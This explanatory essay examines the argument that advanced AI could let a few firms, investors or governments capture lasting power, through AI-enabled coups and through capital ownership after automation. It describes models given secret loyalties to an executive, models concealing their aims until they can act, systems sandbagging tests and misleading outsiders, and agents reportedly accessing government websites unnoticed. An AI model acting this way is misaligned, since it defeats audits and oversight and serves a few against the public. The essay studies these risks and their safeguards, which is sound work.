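# Could a Few Investors, Firms or Governments Capture Advanced AI? The Concentration-of-Power Argument and Its Evidence

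## What the argument claims, step by step

According to the concentration-of-power argument, advanced AI could give a few investors, companies or governments control of most of what matters in the world during the years when mistakes with the technology would do the most damage, and nobody could take that control away afterwards. Other arguments about catastrophic risk from AI concern systems that escape human control or individuals who use AI to make weapons, whereas in this one the AI may do exactly what its owners want.

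In this argument, power is the ability of an actor to get the outcomes it wants even when others resist, a definition that Stead and Hobbs adapt from the sociologist Max Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Capture means that a few actors gain effective control over AI and its uses through force, law or ownership. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The transition period runs from the arrival of AI able to cause catastrophe or reorder power until institutions can handle it. Nobody knows how long it would last. Lock-in is an arrangement of power so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it.

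### The six links

The researcher Rose Hadshar sets out the case in full in *Extreme power concentration*, a recent profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The argument has roughly six steps, though Hadshar does not number them, and most of the reasons given here come from the profile.

1. AI gives very large power to whoever controls it. Big undertakings have so far needed big workforces: the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon runs on 1.5 million. Those people want paying, and enough of them have to find the project at least tolerable. Someone with a large AI workforce could skip the persuading.
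2. Few can build or own it. Training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, cost an estimated $480 million. Developers also keep some systems in-house, and the case for restricting access gets stronger as the systems get more dangerous.
3. Their lead, or their ownership, lasts. An intelligence explosion, meaning rapid and self-reinforcing progress once AI does the work of improving AI, could carry the first developer out of its rivals' reach. Ownership could last without any such lead. About half of world output, some $50 trillion a year, now pays for human labour, and if machines do the work much of that money could go to whoever owns the machines.
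4. Existing checks fail. Governments look after their citizens partly because citizens work, pay taxes and can rebel, and automation weakens all of those reasons. Elections come round every few years, which may be too slow. Voters who rely on an AI adviser may get advice that favours the company behind it.
5. The few act short-sightedly or aggressively. Hadshar suspects that people willing to seize power will tend to have other bad traits, and that even well-meaning rulers drift once nobody can punish them. Rivals who expect the winner to take everything may also gamble to avoid losing.
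6. The result cannot be undone. Strikes and uprisings have no force if machines do the working and the fighting. A government run by AI systems could keep to a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death, and a single world power would have no foreign enemy to bring it down.

The argument needs every step to hold, so it is weaker than any single step. If, for illustration, each of the six steps had an 80 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the whole argument would have about a 26 per cent chance. But several steps can hold in more than one way, and they reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, and political control makes it easier to get rich and to decide what people hear.

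People who fear that a small group will seize control accept every step of the argument, but they need the group's lead to last only long enough for it to act. People who expect owners of capital to gain control gradually also accept every step, but their version requires ownership to last for decades. It doesn't require the owners to be aggressive, since owners who merely neglect everyone else would produce much the same result.

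Those who think competition will spread AI's power usually accept that the technology confers a great deal of it. They deny that only a few can build it, or that anyone's lead will last, and they tend to expect voters, courts and the press to respond in time. The remaining camp, which thinks control by a few would be safer, can accept nearly every step up to the failure of the checks, but it disputes the prediction that those in control will behave badly. In its view, a sole developer has less reason to skimp on safety because it has no competitors, and fewer people can misuse dangerous capabilities if one actor holds them. This camp could accept or reject the claim that control would be permanent, depending on whether it wants that control to end with the transition period.

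### A definition in three parts

Stead and Hobbs break the argument down differently. They define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the actor or group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, in an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

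Acquisition can come from unequal access to the best models or to the hardware that runs them. A gap in access to models might open slowly, quickly through an intelligence explosion, or all at once if someone hacks the systems, seizes them, or gives them a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve one person or group). Stead and Hobbs add that a developer could make its AI widely available and still capture almost all the economic benefit because of how the market works.

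Disempowerment may be political, economic, military or "epistemic", meaning that someone controls what other people are able to know. The most concrete mechanism for entrenchment is that loyal AI systems would carry out a leader's orders directly, removing the leader's dependence on other people. Heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and chief executives have depended on boards and deputies. Power could also become entrenched if human labour loses its bargaining value, if rivals can no longer catch up, if values built into AI systems outlive the people who chose them, or if a society can no longer function without those systems.

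A kind ruler who permanently leaves most people without a say would meet this definition, because it doesn't require cruelty or recklessness. The six-link version also requires bad conduct, so a person can expect extreme concentration in Stead and Hobbs's sense and still think it might turn out tolerably.

The world today is far from meeting the definition. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. The United States earns about a quarter at market exchange rates. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year in a world economy of $110 trillion, or roughly 0.6 per cent. That figure overstates Walmart's share of the economy, because revenue includes the cost of goods it buys from others, while GDP counts only the value each producer adds. Political power is distributed less evenly,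 with almost six billion people living in countries without free and fair elections and over two billion in electoral democracies.

Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between market share, share of income and political power. Nvidia had 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. Walmart's share of world income is at most roughly 0.6 per cent. Neither figure shows whether the company could defy a government, and at present both companies pay taxes and answer to courts. The argument requires market dominance to lead to a large share of income, or income or the AI itself to lead to political power, and either step can fail.

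### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the early vocabulary. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he examined how a project building AI might create a singleton, and introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chooses.

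Readers objected almost at once. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) led an online reading group through the relevant chapter, and the discussion focused on how a small team could outweigh everyone else. A participant posting as paulfchristiano argued that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He also thought others were more likely to take an economically dominant firm's assets by force than a productive firm was to steal the world's resources and get away with it. He granted that a very fast jump in capability, especially a surprising one, could change this, but without one he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. People still disagree about speed, and the version of the argument based on ownership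 is partly a way to avoid relying on a fast jump.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". In April 2026 its chief executive wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that either "a small handful of companies" would hold future power or people would hold it in a decentralised way, and pledged that OpenAI would resist consolidation. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and noted that OpenAI had declared a primary fiduciary duty to humanity in the Charter and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, while Altman's newer text put more weight on society's part in adapting to each level of AI capability.

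Altman's main remedy is to give everyone access to AI. That helps against a gap in capabilities, but it gives customers no say in how a company trains, prices or withdraws its models. Altman also says that democratic processes, not only AI labs, should settle the key decisions. He accepts that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some of its users' empowerment for resilience against new dangers, which is close to the reasoning of people who think control by a few would be safer.

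The argument took its present shape in 2025 in several long treatments, including a report on AI-enabled coups from the research group Forethought, *Gradual Disempowerment* by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, and *The Intelligence Curse* by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. It reached textbooks the same year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes power concentration as a systemic risk, meaning harm that emerges as AI spreads through society without any single actor intending it. This definition fits gradual control through ownership, but somebody has to plan a coup, so under the same scheme a coup looks more like misuse.

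### How a panel of experts rated the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Panellists rated severity only for the risks they knew about, and 80 claimed expertise in power centralisation.

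Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

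| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The differences in mean severity are too small to mean much, and the 95 per cent interval around the 18 per cent figure is 12.1 to 24.8. The experts thought practical measures would more than halve the danger from racing between developers, but would lower the figure for power centralisation by only about seven points. One panellist called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often also best placed to benefit from it. When all the panellists chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent included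 power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

The 18 per cent does not measure the chance of capture, because its category, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", combines political control with inequality. A financial loss above $100 billion counts as catastrophic even if no one gains any political power. Some experts gave economic reasons in their written explanations. One cited the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 stock index, now 38 per cent. Another justified a rating of "severe", one level below catastrophic, by the money investors would lose if large firms squeezed out AI start-ups. Conversely, an authoritarian takeover that stopped short of global collapse or lock-in could count as only severe.

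Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their peers, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. The study is decent evidence that specialists take the problem about as seriously as AI-enabled weapons, but weak evidence of how likely the problem is.

### Concentration without catastrophe

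A critic can accept that AI will greatly concentrate power and still deny that this would be a catastrophe, since oligarchies are common in history and most did not ruin the future. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it harms roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. By these definitions, AI-enabled surveillance that gives a regime control over hundreds of millions of people is catastrophic, while a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove is existential.

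Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the distinction to set a burden of proof. On their account, disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of getting it back. Evidence of the loss does not show that it is permanent, because a society that has not recovered by a given date may still recover later. A claim of permanence must therefore explain why recovery would stay out of reach. They leave open how influence must be distributed among people before humanity as a whole can be said to have it. In a captured world some humans would still be in charge, so calling the outcome existential requires the further moral premise that the influence of a few cannot substitute for everyone else's.

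Hadshar concedes that taking over one government, even a powerful one, would fall far short of controlling all important decisions, since no single institution now makes them all. Hadshar also grants that people without political power might still be far richer than anyone is today, if their rulers allowed it. Hadshar relies partly on the intuition that handing the future to a handful of people is wrong, and describes the more specific arguments for harm as "more brittle".

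One of Hadshar's own examples shows that the argument depends heavily on irreversibility. The Khmer Rouge, a clear case of a few people doing terrible things with unchecked power, killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Its rule lasted less than four years because the Vietnamese army invaded and drove it out. To make such rule permanent, AI would have to prevent outside rescue as well as resistance from within.

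## The view that a small group could seize power with AI

Nobody can carry out a coup without soldiers to take control of the capital, other soldiers to stay out of the way, and officials to keep the ministries running afterwards. Military coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could replace these people, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to take over an established democracy.

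"AI-Enabled Coups" is most concerned about the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. It considers AI far more capable than anything available when it was published. These systems would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computer networks, and would control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. According to the paper, many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

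The argument holds whether or not developers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. If they solve it, they could align a system with one person instead of with the good of society. If they fail without realising, a plotter might take power with the help of systems that later take it for themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) rank the danger of a coup alongside that of AI taking over on its own in *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of their work, and think that coups get much less attention.

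### The size of an AI workforce

In Forethought's calculation for 2030, an AI project can run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system. Each copy can work all 8,760 hours in a year, about five times the roughly 1,750 hours a full-time employee works. The project therefore has the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers, compared with a human labour force of under 4 billion.

These numbers are based on the assumption that each copy of the AI needs no more computation, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), than a human brain needs to do the same thinking. Nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, and published estimates differ by factors of thousands. If the AI needed a hundred times as much as a brain, the range would fall to between 50 and 500 million workers. Elsewhere, Forethought more cautiously writes only of "millions or billions of copies".

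The usable number would be lower still, because copies that serve customers or help to train the next model wouldn't be available for a plot. Forethought also expects AI to think much faster than people, perhaps doing a month's or a year's thinking in a day. But running each copy faster takes up more of a company's chips, so at ten times the speed it could run only about a tenth as many copies.

None of this weakens the argument much, since a plotter wouldn't need billions of workers. If the estimate were a thousand times too high, there would still be 5 to 50 million, far more than the Manhattan Project needed. The workers' abilities matter more than their number, because extra copies don't help with a task that none of them can do. Physical work is the clearest example. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once factories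 mass-produce them, but it accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

### Loyalty to one leader

Forethought's first risk factor is that governments, armies and AI companies could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to a single leader. A general has to earn human soldiers' loyalty and can lose it, and soldiers' reluctance to obey illegal or unethical orders has been an important check on power.

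Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because military and government systems would attract a lot of scrutiny and pressure to make them follow the law. But even leaders with no thought of seizing power have everyday reasons to want obedient systems, and they already have the authority to ask for them. A head of state, for example, is often the formal head of the armed forces. In one invented example, officials buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, and the developer trains the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. If the head of state then gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out.

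Better drafting would not entirely fix this, because in a constitutional crisis a president and a court may disagree about what the law is. A robot army that always sided with the president could be used for a coup, but letting it judge for itself would give it a veto over an elected government. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves questions of legality to human operators. Forethought would want fully autonomous systems to refuse some orders even when a commander insists that they are legal, but recognises that people may be reluctant to trust AI with such judgements.

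### Secret loyalties

Scrutiny does little good if AI systems secretly serve a particular person or group. Forethought thinks a senior executive at a leading AI company is best placed to give models this kind of secret loyalty, although an official, an employee or a foreign government might also try.

Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until they get a chance to act. In April 2025 such deception was basic and easy to detect, and building it into a prominent model would have taken so much technical work that other people would probably have noticed. Automated AI research would make that work easier to hide, because a chief executive could assign it to AI systems without involving any employee. Each generation of models could then pass its secret loyalty on to the next, and some of these models could end up in government offices and weapons. Even careful testing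 by an army might come too late, because the models would have acquired the loyalty long before and would be trying to pass the tests.

Detection methods will improve too, and Forethought concedes that finding a secret loyalty may be no harder than inserting one. It worries that auditors could have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to the model's internal workings and training data.

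### Exclusive access

If everyone had equally capable AI, different groups could keep one another in check. Forethought expects access to the best systems to narrow instead, partly because the number of leading projects may fall. It cites a forecast that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. The first project to automate AI research might leave its competitors behind, and a government might merge the projects into one for security. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described three possible endgames for superintelligence, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). In one of them, a company is powerful enough to shut out every competitor and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run their AI.

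Access could also narrow within a project. When Forethought was writing, employees could use new models with few safety restrictions some months before the public got more restricted versions. Companies may later keep most of their staff away from the strongest models, but employees would find it hard to refuse a chief executive who demanded unrestricted use. Once AI does the research, few employees may be left to object.

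### How each makes the others worse

If a company's internal AI openly obeys its chief executive, the chief executive could use it to put secret loyalties into the models the company sells. Exclusive access to the best AI would help the chief executive hide those loyalties from auditors. A head of state with such access could ask for political advice on getting obedient systems into the army and technical advice on whether those systems were obedient enough to support a coup. Secret loyalties can in turn create exclusive access, if the systems do their best work only for the person they secretly serve and give everyone else poor help or misleading advice. They might also underperform on purpose in tests, so that outsiders wouldn't know what they could do.

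Forethought combines all this in a fictional story set in 2030. The US government merges the country's AI development into one project and gives its director very broad authority. The director replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them make every later system secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation can detect this loyalty, and the armed forces deploy the systems. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

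The story involves many failures, but they aren't independent. Creating a single project removes the competitors who might have detected the loyalties, and leaves the army with only one supplier. For the same reason, a second project of similar strength would make several of the later steps much harder.

A plotter could gain military force in other ways. Commanders might openly build their weapons to obey one person, or an outsider with much better hacking abilities might take control of them. Like secret loyalties, both methods require the armed forces to have already deployed autonomous weapons widely, though not throughout the army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. Secretly building new weapons would avoid that requirement but would need a very large technological lead. An elected leader might gradually dismantle the checks on the office without using force,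 relying on AI for surveillance, propaganda and finding weak points in the constitution.

### Estimates of the risk

The pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates the probability of each main route in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, which Forethought's newsletter also carried in November. Assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what its controllers intend, the article gives odds of roughly 23 per cent that a group of under 25 people will gain control of the future.

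Both assumptions reduce how much the 23 per cent adds to an overall estimate. For someone who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of superintelligence this century and, if it arrives, a 60 per cent chance that developers solve alignment, it adds about 11 percentage points. The 23 per cent is not comparable with the 18 per cent from Saeri's expert panel, which rated a broader kind of harm over only five years.

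Most of the risk involves heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders are less likely, mainly because the government at home would probably notice a company growing dangerously strong and could step in. They still add up to about 8 per cent, or about a third of the total.

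The 23 per cent therefore covers more than coups. An autocrat whose country pulls ahead in AI already holds power at home and doesn't need to seize it. The partnership between a president and a company is closer to Forethought's original concern, since it combines the president's legal authority over the armed forces with the company's technology.

nonplus produced the numbers by mixing gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges. The model makes the guesses consistent with one another but doesn't test them against anything. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total, because it comes with a reason that people can dispute.

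Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that police forces and armies will increasingly need AI to defend against other people's AI. If one company's systems became far better than everyone else's, the state would have to rely on that company for protection, including protection from the company itself, and might no longer be able to stop it. A reader posting as Linch thought it much more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, with the executive branch deciding what the models should aim for.

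### Where the case could fail

Forethought says the risk of a small group seizing power would be significantly higher with a single leading AI project, but still serious with several similarly capable ones. The remaining risk depends on how the group tries to seize power. Competitors with equally good AI could check a company's models for secret loyalties and defend the state against hacking by that company. They would do much less to stop a president whose robot soldiers openly obey presidential orders, because that president needs control of the army, not a lead over other AI developers.

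AI projects that are level today might not remain so. Cotra notes that the top companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. A lead of a few months could mean far more if AI greatly speeds up research. At ten times the present pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's rate. Deliberately keeping the companies level would be difficult, and Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves each less time to make its systems safe.

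Another weak point in this view is that rulers may not be able to trust artificial subordinates. They have strong reasons to want them, as the political scientist Seva Gunitsky explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). A dictator's most capable generals are also the ones best placed to overthrow him, so dictators tend to choose loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could let autocrats watch their subordinates more closely or do without them. But Gunitsky's title is sceptical, and he opens with a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a suspicious king merges his body with his capital so that nobody is left to betray him, and then his dreams start to conspire against him when he falls asleep.

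Secret loyalties give a real ruler the same problem. A president who buys a robot army has to wonder whether it is loyal to the company that built it, and the company's chief executive has to wonder whether an employee or a foreign spy has already secured its loyalty. Developers don't yet have firm control of their systems either. According to Görgen's *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026), OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites belonging to the US Department of Commerce and the securities regulator, which the company had not noticed at the time. A cautious plotter would hesitate to rely on such systems to seize power. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian likewise argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool for authoritarians.

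Distrust would deter some attempts, but people who try to seize power aren't always cautious. An attempt with unreliable AI could still do enormous damage, and it might end with the AI in charge. Distrust also fades if the systems perform well for years, as a secretly loyal system would.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is writing about rogue AI, which has no lawful claim to command anyone. His scepticism applies fairly well to a company chief, who is in much the same position, but poorly to a head of state, whom the army already obeys. It therefore supports nonplus's ranking more than it undermines the overall case that a small group could seize power with AI.

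Finally, a coup might succeed in one country and go no further. Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in AI, and expand from there. That works only if the country has, or can soon get, a decisive strategic advantage over all the others. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes "not much" among the things that might follow the first artificial general intelligence. In that scenario, progress runs into bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and governments cope.

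In that world the coup leader would rule one country and face foreign rivals with similar AI. An American regime would also depend on advanced chips made mostly in Taiwan with Dutch machines, and foreign governments could cut off the supply. Hundreds of millions of people might still live under a ruler who didn't need their cooperation. But the regime's enemies could weaken or outlast it, so the claim that nobody could ever reverse the outcome would be much harder to defend.

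### Safeguards, and who could remove them

Forethought believes that countermeasures could make the risk very low if work starts early enough. Developers would write rules against helping with coups into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and several independent groups would try to make the models break those rules. Auditors would look for secret loyalties in the models, the training data and the code. Security measures would apply to senior executives as well as outsiders.

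Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, so that a single compromised model couldn't control the whole force, and ensure that no one person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also advises against merging AI development into a single project unless other dangers make that necessary.

Shared access is meant to prevent one group from having capabilities that nobody else can match. Forethought wants companies to share them with several independent institutions. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar favoured giving multiple branches of government the best AI systems, which would let a legislature or a court examine what the executive was doing. Cotra is interested in going further by requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, with a third party verifying that they comply. This would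 make it hard for a company to keep a secret advantage, but it would also put dangerous capabilities on the market. Sharing with a few public institutions avoids most of that problem, but everyone else would have to rely on those institutions.

Audits had made little progress by late 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and Görgen points out that no public authority receives the audit reports or can impose penalties. A board may catch a disloyal engineer, but it is a weak check on a chief executive who dominates it.

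One objection to these safeguards is that a leader on the way to seizing power could remove them. 80,000 Hours lists this as one reason the problem may be hard to solve, and Forethought calls it a real risk. Forethought replies that some safeguards, such as government oversight of a company or terms of service that the software itself enforces, can't be removed unilaterally. Others would be harder to remove once they were working well and people understood the reasons for them. Many leaders might also consider a coup only if an easy opportunity came up, and safeguards could prevent such opportunities. Powerful people also have reason to support safeguards, since most would lose out if a rival took over.

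The reply is convincing about a company chief, who can't abolish government oversight, but less so about a head of government, who appoints many of the overseers, can invoke emergency powers and may control the legislature. A company could refuse to let its models help a president seize power, and if there were several suppliers, the president would have to win over more than one. But if the president and the leading company were working together, neither would check the other, and courts, legislators and rival companies would have to stop them both.

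## The view that owners of capital gain control without a seizure

If machines did nearly all the work and a few people owned the machines, those owners could come to control most of the world without plotting to do so, breaking the law or using military force. Their share of the world's income would grow as the share paid in wages shrank, and wealth on that scale might eventually buy political control.

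*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, sets out the economics of this view. It starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing until wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future in which machines can replace labour. Without a steep worldwide tax on capital, they write, "approximately everything" would then end up with the people who were richest when the change came, or with their heirs.

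They don't predict when full automation will happen. They use the term to mean that machines are plentiful and can produce every good and service, or a close substitute. People might still work, and might even be well paid.

### Why piling up capital has limited itself

Capital here means everything productive besides labour, from a barber's scissors to the equipment in a factory. A worker who already has two hammers gets little use from a third, so when the rich accumulate capital faster than the workforce grows, each unit of capital earns less. Workers earn more because they have more equipment to work with.

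Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. Each owner can get richer by digging another well, but if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises, so their combined income drops and everyone who uses water benefits.

This helps to explain why the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers, has historically stayed between 20 and 40 per cent in developed countries. It has recently risen as high as 44 per cent in American non-farm business, although economists dispute how much of the rise comes from changes in accounting.

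Most of the evidence contradicts Piketty's belief that capital could already replace labour easily. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital is not a ready substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, capital's share of income tends to be smaller in those with more capital per worker. Inventors also concentrate on saving labour, which would make little sense if labour weren't the scarce input.

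Machines that can build, run and repair other machines would remove the limit, because a new machine would no longer need a worker, but nothing is made that way yet. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Patel's interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, discusses how much of a product's value comes from capital across its whole supply chain. For American computers and electronics, the share is about 50 per cent and very stable. People still do much of the work behind even these products.

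### The capital share in numbers

What matters is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily production can replace labour with capital. Above 1, piling up capital raises the capital share, and below 1 it lowers it. Economists often use a production function in which this elasticity is constant:

$$Y = \left[a\,K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

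*Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and σ is the elasticity. If markets are competitive, each unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output. Multiplying that by the amount of capital and dividing by total output gives the capital share, where *k* is capital per worker:

$$s_K = \frac{a\,k^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}}{a\,k^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)}$$

With units chosen so that *k* equals 1 today, *a* is today's capital share. Suppose that share is one third, so owners receive one dollar for every two that workers receive. Suppose also that capital per worker then grows a hundredfold while technology stays the same.

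At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio of capital income to labour income falls from 1:2 to 1:200 and the capital share drops to about 0.5 per cent. At an elasticity of 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio rises tenfold to 5:1 and the capital share reaches about 83 per cent. At an elasticity of 1, where the production function takes a limiting form, the capital share does not change.

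| Elasticity | Capital share | Output per worker | Wage per worker | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 0.02 times |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 83% | 16 times | 4 times | 40 times |

In the first row, the owners have a hundred times as much capital but together earn about 2 per cent of what they used to. In the last row, wages quadruple, although workers' share of income falls from 67 to 17 per cent. Trammell stresses this possibility in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. Wages could also fall, for example if a world with many robots ran short of natural resources, or if investors moved capital out of the tools that make workers productive. But the argument about ownership doesn't depend on anyone getting poorer.

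### Who owns the capital

A high capital share of income would produce inequality only if ownership of capital were unequal. If everyone owned an equal part of every company, everyone would receive the same amount even if all income came from capital. Actual ownership is very unequal, and the assets most likely to gain from AI have the fewest owners.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel estimate it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. They lowered the wealth figure from 0.83 after the report they had relied on went offline. The wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of shares in public companies, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or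 owe more than they own.

The poorer half of the population hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes, and cheap houses aren't used to build robots or run data centres. Shares in young AI companies could gain far more value, but ordinary savers often can't buy them directly. Privately held firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of proprietary technology, which outsiders find hard to value and firms don't want to reveal.

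They expect the gap to keep widening after full automation. If everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. But the rich have historically saved a larger share of their income, and large investors can pay for better advice and get into private deals. Even small differences in returns compound over time. If one investor earns 10 per cent a year while others earn 8, and all of them reinvest everything, that investor's wealth relative to the others' grows 2.5 times in fifty years and more than six times in a century.

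New founders now interrupt this process by building companies that take business from the firms behind old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect that to end once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody owns. Workers could no longer build wealth by saving from their wages, and poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is importing equipment that makes their labour more productive. Family trusts could stop heirs from squandering what they inherit.

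AI might weaken some of these forces by making private companies easier to value or by helping small savers pool their money. Trammell and Patel accept that this could narrow the gap in returns, but they doubt the gap would close completely.

Wealth would also buy more than it does today. Rich people often struggle to turn money into results because the most talented employees are scarce, hard to recognise and sometimes unwilling to take the job at any salary. An investor who could run as many copies of an expert AI as they could afford wouldn't have that problem. Talented people without money would have much less to offer.

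### How far the share could rise

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, perhaps by a lot, but objects to the leap from a rising share to a share of 100 per cent. He distinguishes three cases. In the first, the historical one, capital and labour need each other and capital's share stays at around 30 to 40 per cent. In the second, machines replace workers easily and capital's share climbs to 50, 60 or even 70 per cent before levelling off. Labour's share approaches zero only in the third, and Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel go straight to it without considering the second.

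He sees two ways to reach that extreme. One is for machines to be perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which people have even a comparative advantage. This requires an infinite elasticity, so one above 1 is far from enough. Albrecht adds that labour would then be worthless, which is too strong. In Trammell's simplest model of perfect substitution, workers still earn whatever they add to output, and their share of income disappears only as the number of machines grows.

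The other way is for capital to grow without limit. Investors will keep adding machines only while the return covers depreciation and pays them for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year. If the return on another machine falls below that total, accumulation stops and the capital share settles below 100 per cent.

In the worked example, with an elasticity of 2, the return on capital falls as machines accumulate, but never below a third of its starting level. Suppose the return starts at 12 per cent before depreciation, and investors require 8 per cent, 5 to cover depreciation and 3 to compensate them for waiting. They would stop adding machines once capital per worker had quadrupled, when capital's share of income would be 50 per cent. Capital per worker would rise a hundredfold, and capital's share to 83 per cent, only if machines also became cheaper or more productive.

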